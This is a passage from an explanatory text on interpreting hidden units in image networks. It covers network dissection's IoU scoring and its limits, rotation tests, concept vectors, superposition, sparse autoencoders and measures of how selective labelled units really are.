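Adding up the pixels first also avoids dividing zero by zero. Most photographs contain no lamp, and a lamp unit should be inactive in most of these, so an IoU calculated for each image would often be undefined. The disadvantage is that large lamps count for more than small ones, so a unit that responds to lamps in close-up but misses every small lamp in the background can still score well.

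### How the size of a concept limits its score

Because the threshold fixes the size of a unit's mask at about 0.5% of all positions, a unit can't score well on a concept that covers far more than that. Let s be the share of positions that the concept covers. If s is larger than 0.005, the best possible mask lies entirely inside the concept. The overlap is then 0.005 and the union is s, so

highest possible IoU = 0.005/s.

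If a concept covers a fraction s of positions, and s is at least the 0.005 covered by the unit's mask, their intersection over union can be at most 0.005/s. This is above the 0.04 threshold only if s is below 0.005/0.04 = 0.125, so no unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of positions, even if the unit responds to nothing else. For concepts smaller than the mask, the limit is s/0.005, so a concept that covers less than 0.02% of positions can't pass either.

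The same arithmetic gives the share of a unit's mask that has to fall on a concept for the score to reach 0.04.

| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must fall on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 11.5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42.3% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

The cut-off is thus lenient for small concepts and severe for large ones. If a concept covers 0.5% of positions, a unit can pass with more than 90% of its mask outside the concept. The overlap is still about 15 times what a randomly placed mask would have, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. But calling the unit a "lamp detector" could make readers think it detects lamps much more accurately than it does.

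These limits are approximate because the program sets the threshold on the coarse activation map but draws the mask after enlarging the map. Interpolation can spread a very strong response over neighbouring pixels or shrink a response that barely exceeded the threshold, so the mask may cover somewhat more or less than 0.5% of the pixels.

The other reason is that the 0.5% applies to all of Broden, while the IoU uses only images with labels of the right kind. Texture labels, for example, appear on at most 6,580 images, about a tenth of Broden. If all of a unit's strongest responses were in those images, its mask would cover about 5% of their area, and the limit for a large texture would be about ten times higher.

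The limit is more reliable for colours, because almost every image has colour labels. The pixels are divided among eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of positions and can't score above roughly 0.055. A unit that responds to one of the more common colours may be unable to pass.

### The choice of thresholds

The journal version tested the effect of the activation threshold by varying the share of activations above it from 0.25% to 4% for the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. Shares below 0.5% produced fewer object detectors. With larger shares, more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit labelled "painting" and another labelled "horse" both became "brown" when the threshold was low enough.

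The size limit helps explain this. At 4%, the limit is 0.04/s instead of 0.005/s, so large concepts such as colours can score eight times higher than before. Units also respond to different things at different activation strengths. The horse unit's strongest activations fall on horses, while its weaker ones extend to brown things in general. Network dissection uses 0.5% to find the specific concept that a unit responds to most strongly. "Horse" is a reasonable name for that concept, but it doesn't describe everything that activates the unit.

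The other threshold is the IoU cut-off of 0.04. In the original paper, Bau, Zhou and colleagues say that changing it alters the number of detectors in every network but leaves the networks in the same order. This is a good defence of their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular unit with a score of 0.05 deserves its label.

Low scores are also common. MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, published a report on a fifth convolutional layer in which 102 of 256 units pass the cut-off, covering 64 concepts. A car unit has the best score, 0.19, and only 16 of the 102 units reach 0.10. The score of the one unit labelled "lamp" rounds to 0.04 but is just below the cut-off. Scores can be higher in deeper networks. The project page of Bau, Zhou and colleagues lists a train unit with a score of 0.29 in ResNet, a much deeper network.

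The same report contains possible signs of the size limit. "Sky" is the best label for four units, and all four fail. "Wall" isn't the best label for any unit, although walls often take up much of an indoor photograph. The layer may have no good wall unit, but the method would have trouble finding one if it did.

The report also shows how much the count of unique detectors depends on the vocabulary. "Dotted" and "polka-dotted" count as two concepts, and "skyscraper" counts once as an object and once as a scene. Merging each pair in Broden would have given the same layer fewer unique detectors.

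The journal version lists other limitations. Broden has no label for "the corner of a room", so a unit that responds to corners gets a low score or a misleading label. A unit that responds only to the wooden legs of stools may score too low on "chair" to pass the threshold. The method also misses concepts that several units represent together. In their 2020 follow-up, Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand-made labels with the output of a segmentation network, a program trained to label every pixel of an image.

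### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau, Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the unit labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. They started with the descriptions that people had written for the 2015 study and kept only the units whose description other raters accepted. A rater then saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted, along with a word or short phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of those regions. Phrases from people and from network dissection appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which were which.

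| Convolutional layer | Units with an accepted human description | Human descriptions judged to fit | Dissection labels judged to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels do worse than the human ones in every layer. The gap is 45 percentage points in the first layer and smallest, at 20 points, in the second and fifth. Bau, Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor first-layer result to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of the early units well. The program has to choose from Broden's labels, so it can't write "diagonal edge", for instance, as a person can.

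Results also varied with the type of concept. The journal version reports that, for units in the fifth layer, raters accepted 75% of the dissection labels for objects and 86% for scenes, but only 39% for textures. They accepted 96% of the human descriptions of those texture units, so the units did have a recognisable theme. The low acceptance of texture labels matters for the detector counts because these labels account for 35 of the 102 detectors in MIT CSAIL's report.

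The percentages cover only units that people could describe, which leaves out 62 of the 256 units in the fifth layer. If 71% of the labels for the remaining 194 fit, raters would accept the labels of about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. The raters also judged only each unit's strongest responses.

When people and the program name a unit differently, it is not always obvious which name is better. In the fourth layer, people called one unit "windows", while dissection labelled it "chequered". People called another unit "horizontal lines", while dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Rows of windows look chequered, and a crosswalk consists of parallel lines, so the highlighted regions fit either name. Only photographs that show one without the other, such as a picture of a chequered tablecloth, could show which name is better.

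### What the 2017 comparisons found

Colours and textures dominated the first two layers of AlexNet, and most object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. This matched reports from 2015. The variety of concepts also seems to grow with depth. In MIT CSAIL's report on a third convolutional layer, 101 of 384 units pass but cover only 38 concepts, while the 102 units in the fifth-layer report cover 64.

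Bau, Zhou and colleagues then compared the last convolutional layers of networks with different designs. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which has the fewest layers of the four. The journal version added DenseNet, which came second. Networks trained on Places had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet. Bau, Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising the many objects in a scene helps a network recognise the scene.

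The slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the numbers for object detectors in two of these designs.

| Network | Trained on | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |

Scene training gives AlexNet a clear advantage. For ResNet, the result depends on the measure, because the ImageNet version has more object detectors but they cover fewer objects. Network size also complicates the ranking of designs. When both learn from Places, ResNet covers about twice as many objects as AlexNet, but it has eight times as many units. The journal version acknowledges that counting unique detectors may favour large networks, and it reports that VGG came first when the count was divided by the number of units.

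To test the effect of width more directly, Bau, Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, increased the fifth convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard network's, but it had many more detectors and unique detectors. Increasing the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. More units therefore help up to a point, and ResNet's lead is probably not due to width alone. However, removing the fully connected layers may account for part of the initial increase in detectors.

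The training task strongly affected which detectors a network had. Self-supervised networks learn from tasks whose answers come from the data itself, such as reordering the shuffled pieces of an image or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Those tested in 2017 had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to networks trained on human labels. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since it never received colour as an input. The network that predicted sound had some detectors for people and cars, which make characteristic noises. These results suggest that units come to represent what the task requires. However, they come from early self-supervised methods, nearly all tested on AlexNet, and may not apply to later ones.

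The journal version added a network trained to caption photographs, which had many object detectors. This fits the same explanation because captions mention objects, although the captioning network had a different design from the self-supervised ones.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues also dissected AlexNet at different stages of training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the 2.4 million scene photographs. They found no sign that units in the fifth layer started as texture detectors and later became object detectors, but individual units did change. The journal version describes two that responded to roads before one became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. Cars and airplanes often appear on roads and runways, so these units may have first responded to the surroundings of the objects they later detected.

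Units also changed when the researchers trained an existing network further on a different task. When they moved an AlexNet from ImageNet to Places, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer kept their concept. A detector for white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors came to respond to horses and cows. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. The white-dog detector's label changed completely, but some of what it responded to, such as whiteness, may have stayed the same.

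Networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better when the researchers reused their activations for new classification tasks, but the relationship is loose. For example, the ResNet trained on ImageNet did best on a test of recognising human actions, although the one trained on Places had more unique object detectors.

Starting AlexNet's training from different random weights had little effect on the number of detectors, so the larger differences between networks are less likely to be due to chance. Training without dropout, which randomly switches off units, produced more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, slightly improved accuracy but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau, Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation helps a network spread a concept across a combination of units, where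 a method that scores one unit at a time would miss it.

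## Is the single unit the right internal part to explain?

Network dissection scores each hidden unit separately, which makes sense if each concept tends to have its own unit, but nothing in the design of a layer requires this. The next layer computes weighted sums of all the units' activations, so it can detect a lamp from a pattern spread over ten units as easily as from one. The activations of n units at one position are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, and a set of n weights defines a direction in that space. A single unit corresponds to a direction with only one non-zero weight.

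### Random directions

Four years before network dissection, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, claimed that single units have no special status. They took images that a network had not trained on and searched for those with the highest value of

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ,

where the a's are the activations of a layer's units and the v's are weights. First they set one weight to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives a unit's maximally activating images. Then they chose all the weights at random.

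Szegedy and colleagues laid out rows of the images that most strongly activated single units and random directions in activation space, both for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet. In one row for a single MNIST unit, the digits shared a round lower stroke, and in one for a random direction, they shared a loop at the lower left. The rows for random directions looked as coherent as the rows for units, for both digits and photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

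Szegedy and colleagues judged coherence by eye from a few rows of images and gave no score for it. Coherent rows are also easy to find in MNIST, because it contains only ten digits and many of them share strokes. A direction's top images are a tiny fraction of the images that activate it, and Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting them doesn't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

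### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues tested the claim that random directions are as meaningful as units by counting unique detectors. If the claim is right, replacing every unit in a layer with a random direction should leave that number about the same.

They used the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. At each position, its 256 units give 256 activations, which form a vector a. They multiplied this vector by a random orthogonal matrix Q:

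r = Qa.

An orthogonal matrix rotates the space (or reflects it, which they ruled out) and preserves all lengths and angles. Each of the 256 numbers in r is the activation along a random direction perpendicular to the other 255. The transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation, so if g is the rest of the network, g(Qᵀr) equals g(a). A network that applies Qᵀ to r before continuing therefore gives every image exactly the same scores as before.

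The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The count fell sharply in both, and further in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

Two units are enough to see how labels can disappear while the output stays the same. Suppose unit 1 responds to lamps and unit 2 to cars. Turning the pair by 45 degrees gives

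r₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and r₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2.

If the next layer originally calculated 3a₁ + a₂, it can get the same number from the rotated values by calculating 2.83r₁ − 1.41r₂.

| At this position | a₁ | a₂ | r₁ | r₂ | 3a₁ + a₂ | 2.83r₁ − 1.41r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 | 12 | 12 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer loses no information, but r₁ is now equally high for lamps and cars. Its mask still covers 0.5% of all positions, so about half of it now falls where unit 2 was active instead of unit 1. Suppose that lamps also cover 0.5% of positions and that unit 1 had an IoU of 0.06 for "lamp", which is fairly typical of detectors in this layer. Halving the overlap lowers the score to about 0.03, below the cut-off of 0.04. The other direction, r₂, is negative for lamps and can keep the label "car", so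 the rotation reduces the pair's labels from two to one.

With 256 units, the mixing goes much further. The squared weights in each row of Q add up to 1, so a typical weight has magnitude 1/16 and no unit dominates the combination.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α runs from 0 for no rotation to 1 for the full rotation. In the two-unit example, α = 0.5 would turn the pair by 22.5 degrees, and the first direction would be 0.92a₁ + 0.38a₂, which still responds mostly to lamps. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation increased. A network can therefore be more or less aligned with its units, and a small misalignment only slightly degrades the labels.

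### Why units line up with concepts at all

A follow-up experiment in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* makes the alignment more puzzling. The researchers froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet, reset the later layers to random weights and retrained them. The network reached 51.9% accuracy when the later layers received the original activations and 51.7% when they received rotated ones. Later layers can evidently learn about equally well from either, so they don't need concepts to line up with units.

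The usual explanation is that ReLU sets negative activations to zero in each unit separately, so it treats the units' own axes differently from every other direction. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) call this explanation anecdotal and offer a more formal argument for it.

Bau and colleagues used the rotation result to suggest why batch normalisation left AlexNet with far fewer detectors. Rescaling the activations removes differences of scale between units, which they thought makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. The network would then lose detectors much as it does under a random rotation. This is plausible but untested. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and doesn't mix units, so any rotation would have to come from training. It also doesn't always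 prevent units from aligning with concepts, since ResNet normally uses batch normalisation and had the most unique detectors of the designs tested in 2017.

### Better than random is not best

The rotation test refutes the strong form of Szegedy and colleagues' claim, at least for network dissection's measure of meaning. When the MIT researchers compared the best unit for each of five concepts with the best rotated direction, the unit usually did better on both appearance and IoU. For heads, however, the rotated direction's top images also looked highly consistent, and only the score over the whole data set showed that it matched the concept less well. This suggests that Szegedy and colleagues' rows of images looked convincing because a few top images can make a direction look more selective than it is.

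But the rotation test compares units only with directions chosen at random. A random direction is a weak comparison because it gives weight to all 256 units, whether or not they are related. The test can't rule out that a deliberately chosen combination, such as three units that respond to different kinds of lamp, would detect lamps better than any of the three alone.

### Concepts spread over several units

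Fong and Vedaldi (2018) did that kind of search in *Net2Vec*, using the same labelled images as network dissection and mainly studying an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer. At each position, their method adds up the weights of the units whose activation exceeds their usual 0.5% threshold, and marks the position as part of the concept if the total is positive. They compared the resulting outlines with those of the best single unit on images not used to choose the weights or the unit.

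They also tested the combination on a simpler task, detecting whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Tell whether it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

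A single unit is itself one of the possible combinations, so with enough training examples, a learned combination should never do worse than a single unit. Most of the failures came from a lack of examples. For 133 concepts in the fifth layer, the combination was worse at detecting whether the concept was present, and 103 of these concepts appeared in at most 20 training images. Very small objects also caused failures in the outlining task.

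Some of the advantage in outlining probably comes from the threshold. A single unit's mask can cover only about 0.5% of positions, which caps its score on anything large, whereas a combination can join many such masks. This is clearest for colours, where combinations beat single units by up to four times and performance peaked at 128 units, compared with 16 for objects and 8 for parts and materials. The peak at 128 doesn't necessarily mean the network needs that many units to represent "red". The second task avoids the threshold problem because it uses average activations and no threshold, and combinations still did better than single units for most concepts. There, extra units stopped helping at about 50 for most kinds of concept and at about 15 for scenes.

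Units also help encode more than one concept. One unit in the fifth layer was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. "Farm animal's torso" would describe it well, but the vocabulary lacks that label. Fong and Vedaldi argue that some sharing is unavoidable, because a layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene. AlexNet's fifth layer, for example, has 256 units, while the labelled images cover 1,197 concepts.

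Their results also change the interpretation of the 2017 comparison of training tasks, in which self-supervised networks had few object detectors. Combining units improved scores by five to six times for self-supervised networks and by two to four times for networks trained on human labels. The self-supervised networks may have represented more of the concepts than their detector counts suggested, but in a form that scoring single units could not detect.

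The learned weights also give each concept a direction, so the closeness of two concepts can be measured by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. In the fifth layer, the concepts closest to "bedroom" were headboard (0.90), bed (0.85) and pillow (0.84). Adding and subtracting directions also gives sensible results, although the matches are much weaker. For example, "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" comes closest to "sky", with a cosine of 0.17.

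Single units are still relevant. For about 82% of the concepts in the fifth layer, the units that scored well on their own also tended to receive larger positive weights in the combination. A unit labeled with a concept often does help represent it, but the label leaves out the other units that contribute. For "dog" and "train", for example, the best single unit missed the object entirely in many photographs that contained one, because its activation never reached the threshold.

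### Testing a concept that the user chooses

Net2Vec needs images with labelled concepts, and it doesn't show whether the network's answer depends on the directions it finds. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which addresses both problems. After the network is trained, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as photographs of striped things. The network doesn't need to have learned from labels for stripes.

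The program runs the examples and a set of random images through the network up to a chosen layer. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations, and the classifier's weights give a direction v that points towards the examples. For each image of the class under study, it then calculates how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly along v:

sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v,

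where ∇S(a) is the gradient of the class score S with respect to the layer's activations a. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive. If moving towards "striped" would raise the score for "zebra" in 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Repeating the procedure with random images in place of the examples shows how often a meaningless direction would do as well.

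The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that recognises doctors. A heat map can show that the network used a person's face, while TCAV can test whether the concept "woman" affected the score. But the user has to think of the concept first, so TCAV can test a suspicion but can't list everything the network represents.

A more basic objection applies to any method that trains a classifier to find a direction. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, considers a layer with a separate unit for every combination of shape and colour, such as red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. A linear classifier could detect "red" perfectly by adding the red-circle and red-square units, but Olah argues that it would be wrong to say the layer has a part that represents red as such. A direction found in this way shows that the information is available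 in the layer, but not that the network itself uses that direction.

### More patterns than units

If the network has simply mixed up the axes, as in the rotation test, the right rotation would give every concept its own axis. Olah calls this case trivial. No rotation can do this if the layer represents more patterns than it has units, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks represent these extra patterns by letting the directions overlap.

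Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a set of course notes, describes the small networks that Elhage, Olah and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used to study this. Each network squeezes a list of pattern strengths x through a few hidden units and tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one pattern. For example, with two hidden units and b set to zero, the directions of three patterns can be (0.5, 0.87) for lamp, (0.5, −0.87) for car and (−1, 0) for grass, each 120 degrees from the other two. To recover a pattern's strength, the network multiplies each unit's activation by the matching number in the pattern's direction, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero.

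| Patterns present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered lamp | Recovered car | Recovered grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one pattern is present, the network recovers it exactly. Without ReLU, the lamp would also produce −0.5 for car and for grass, and ReLU removes this interference. When two patterns occur together, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three occur, it recovers none of them.

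How well this arrangement works therefore depends on how often patterns occur together. If each pattern occurs independently in 1% of images, about 1% of the images with any pattern contain more than one; if each occurs in half of all images, more than half do. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that the networks they trained used superposition when the patterns were rare and the network had a ReLU. Otherwise the networks kept the most important patterns, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest.

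Looking at the two units separately would be misleading. Unit 1 responds equally to lamps and cars, which makes it polysemantic. Neither unit responds positively to grass, so their maximally activating images would leave it out, even though the network represents grass just as well as lamps and cars.

These experiments used artificial data in which the researchers knew the patterns in advance. They show that superposition can arise in training and when it is worthwhile, but not how much of it there is in a network trained on photographs, where nobody has a list of the patterns to check against.

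### Learning a dictionary

If a layer's patterns lie along unknown and possibly overlapping directions, dictionary learning is one way to find them. It searches for a set of directions, called dictionary elements, that can rebuild each of the layer's activations using only a few of them at a time. This doesn't require labels.

*CRAFT* (2022) does this with non-negative matrix factorisation. The program cuts random crops from a set of images, which in an example from *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) all show parachutes, and records the activations of p units for each of n crops in a matrix A. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

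A ≈ ZDᵀ, with every entry of Z and D at least zero.

D has one column for each of r dictionary elements, and Z records how much of each element is in each crop. (The paper uses the letters U and W instead.) Suppose a layer has three units and the dictionary has two elements, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) is then twice the first element plus once the second. Both elements include the middle unit, so its activation of 3 is ambiguous by itself, but the factorisation splits it into 2 from the first element and 1 from the second.

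Because no entry can be negative, elements can only add to one another. This rules out solutions in which large amounts of different elements cancel out, which would be hard for a person to interpret. For a new image, the program keeps D fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best rebuild the image's activations. *CRAFT* can also repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer to break an element down into simpler ones.

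A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns a vector of activations a into a code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of a:

z = σ(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc), â = W_dec z + b_pre.

The W's are weight matrices, the b's are constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is a dictionary element. Training makes â as close to a as possible while keeping most entries of z at zero. Some versions keep z sparse by penalising its size, and others by keeping only its k largest entries.

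*CRAFT* describes activations with few elements, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually has more elements than the layer has units. The autoencoder can therefore, in principle, handle superposition by separating concepts that share units. In the example with three patterns in two units, an autoencoder with three elements could use the directions for lamp, car and grass as the rows of W_enc. The activations (0.5, 0.87) would then become the code (1, 0, 0), which has a separate entry for each pattern. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability to separate concepts as the reason for using sparse autoencoders on vision models.

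### Single units against searched-for directions

Klindt and colleagues compared single units with several kinds of learned direction. They needed a score that didn't depend on a vocabulary, so they used LPIPS to measure how similar a direction's top five images were to one another. LPIPS uses a trained network to estimate how alike two images look to people. To validate the measure, they used it to repeat a task that people had already done, choosing which of two images would activate a unit. The LPIPS choices agreed reasonably well with people's in the early layers of a ResNet, reaching up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreed less in later layers.

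They therefore used an early 256-unit layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. The best directions came from K-means, which sorts the images' activations into groups and uses the centre of each group as a direction. These directions scored higher than the single units and higher than directions from two more elaborate methods, non-negative matrix factorisation and a sparse autoencoder.

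Klindt and colleagues then summed the activations of the two units in each possible pair. Most pairs scored lower than the better of their two units, but many scored higher. Units that were already easy to interpret gained the least from pairing. These results fit both the rotation test and Net2Vec. Mixing units indiscriminately usually makes them harder to interpret, but some well-chosen mixtures are easier to interpret than any of their individual units.

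The result has two weaknesses. K-means groups images that produce similar activations, so its directions may have an advantage on a score that rewards similar top images. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between units and K-means directions when they repeated the analysis on untrained networks. Part of the advantage must therefore come from the images or the network's design rather than from training, so coherent top images don't prove that the network learned a direction.

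Later experiments have asked people to compare units with dictionary elements directly, which avoids relying on an automatic score.

### Disputes over learned dictionaries

A hidden unit is part of the network, so two researchers who dissect the same layer study the same units. Dictionary elements depend on the network, but also on the method used to learn them, the number of elements and the data. If retraining the autoencoder produced different elements, their labels would partly describe the autoencoder's training run instead of the network.

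By 2026, this had become a serious dispute. Chiaburu and colleagues cite three studies in which sparse autoencoders gave more interpretable results than a model's own units. All three studied models of text or proteins, so they give only indirect support for using the method on photographs. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite five papers from 2025 and 2026, including work by Hindupur and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose, as evidence that the learned concepts are fragile or unstable.

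Their own experiments test whether the usual measures can identify a good dictionary. They trained three types of sparse autoencoder on the activations of three vision models, using three image collections. All 27 autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of their variation. To score each element, they had one program caption small patches of the images that activated it most. A language model then guessed the element's concept from the captions and predicted how active the element would be on patches of other images. The correlation between predicted and real activations averaged only 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the elements can be named.

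The main comparison is among autoencoders, so the low scores don't show that single units would do better. Some of the failures may also come from captions that leave out visual details. But this score didn't correlate with another measure designed for the same purpose, which compares the images that activate an element. Measures of the dictionary's structure were no more reliable. According to the theory behind sparse autoencoders, a good dictionary has few elements active at a time, and their directions are close to right angles to each other. In these experiments, the sparser autoencoders tended to have pairs of elements pointing in almost the same direction. Sparsity varied with the type of autoencoder, so some other difference between the three types may be responsible, but sparsity alone is not enough to identify a good dictionary.

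Zhou and colleagues describe an instability that would remain even if every training run produced the same dictionary. Researchers usually interpret an element by looking at images that activate it above some threshold. A small change in the threshold can replace many of these images, particularly those that only just qualified, and so change what the element appears to mean. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues compared this hard cut-off with a method that weights images gradually more as their activation increases. At the two higher thresholds they tested, a similar small change in the required activation altered the selection about twice as much under the hard cut-off. Single units can have the same problem, so it isn't an argument against dictionaries in particular.

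Another criticism applies to both units and dictionary elements. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several papers which argue that some concepts don't correspond to a single direction at all, and a 2026 paper by Bhalla and colleagues that recommends studying curved surfaces in activation space instead. For example, as a camera circles a lamp, the activations may trace a closed loop, which needs at least two dimensions. A dictionary could cover the loop with many elements, one for each range of angles. Each element might have a sensible label, but it might not be clear from the list that the elements belong together.

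## How far can the label given to a unit be trusted?

Precision and recall measure how well a label such as "lamp" fits a unit. Here, precision is the share of the unit's strong responses that fall on lamps, and recall is the share of lamps that the unit responds to strongly. Both measures also apply to directions and dictionary elements.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with photographs of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active for only the first three, so its correct label is "pet".

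| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A label that is too narrow has low precision, and one that is too broad has low recall. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.) Intersection over union penalises both mistakes, since

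1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

At network dissection's cut-off of 0.04 for intersection over union, 1/precision and 1/recall add up to 26, so a unit with a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.0625 just passes as a detector. Such a unit responds mostly outside the concept and misses more than nine tenths of the concept's area.

### Units that respond to other things too

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked whether any hidden unit is selective enough to be called a "detector". They ran ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs through an AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. Each photograph has one class label, so they counted whole images, whereas network dissection counts pixels. They applied several measures of selectivity to the same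 units. One unit responded most strongly to monarch butterflies.

| Measure | What it compares | Butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that show the class | 0.98 |
| Mean activity selectivity | (mean for the class − mean for the rest) / (sum of the two means) | 0.92 |
| Recall at the same threshold | Share of the class's images that are among those 60 | 0.05 |
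| Maximum informedness | Highest value, at any threshold, of recall + share of other images below the threshold − 1 | 0.82 |
| Localist selectivity | Whether every image of the class activates the unit more than every other image does | No |

The top images make this unit look like a better butterfly detector than it is. Of the top 60, 59 show monarchs, but there are 1,241 monarchs in all, and 72 of them didn't activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold includes more monarchs but adds far more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold with the highest informedness showed something other than a monarch, though their other figures for the unit imply slightly less, at most about 98.7%.

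That last result is harsher than it needs to be, because informedness counts errors as a proportion of each group and monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the images. A threshold that admits a tenth of the other images looks good by this measure, even though that tenth is about 72,000 images. A user who cared about false alarms would choose a stricter threshold, but the units did poorly with strict thresholds too. When Gale and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the best unit in the sample detected 8% of the images in its class.

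They also examined units that network dissection had labelled "bus" in two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from three classes of bus. For each unit, they counted how many of the 100 images that activated it most were of buses.

| Network and training data | "Bus" units | IoU in network dissection | Precision in the top 100 | Units with mostly buses in the top 100 |
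|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Places | 7 | 0.04–0.15 | 0.08–0.53 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, Places | 17 | 0.04–0.17 | 0.00–0.41 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 25 | 0.04–0.11 | 0.00–0.58 | 2 |

Only three of the 49 units responded mostly to buses, even at their highest activations. The unit with the highest IoU in the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet had no buses among the 100 images that activated it most, although its average activation was about three times as high for buses as for other images.

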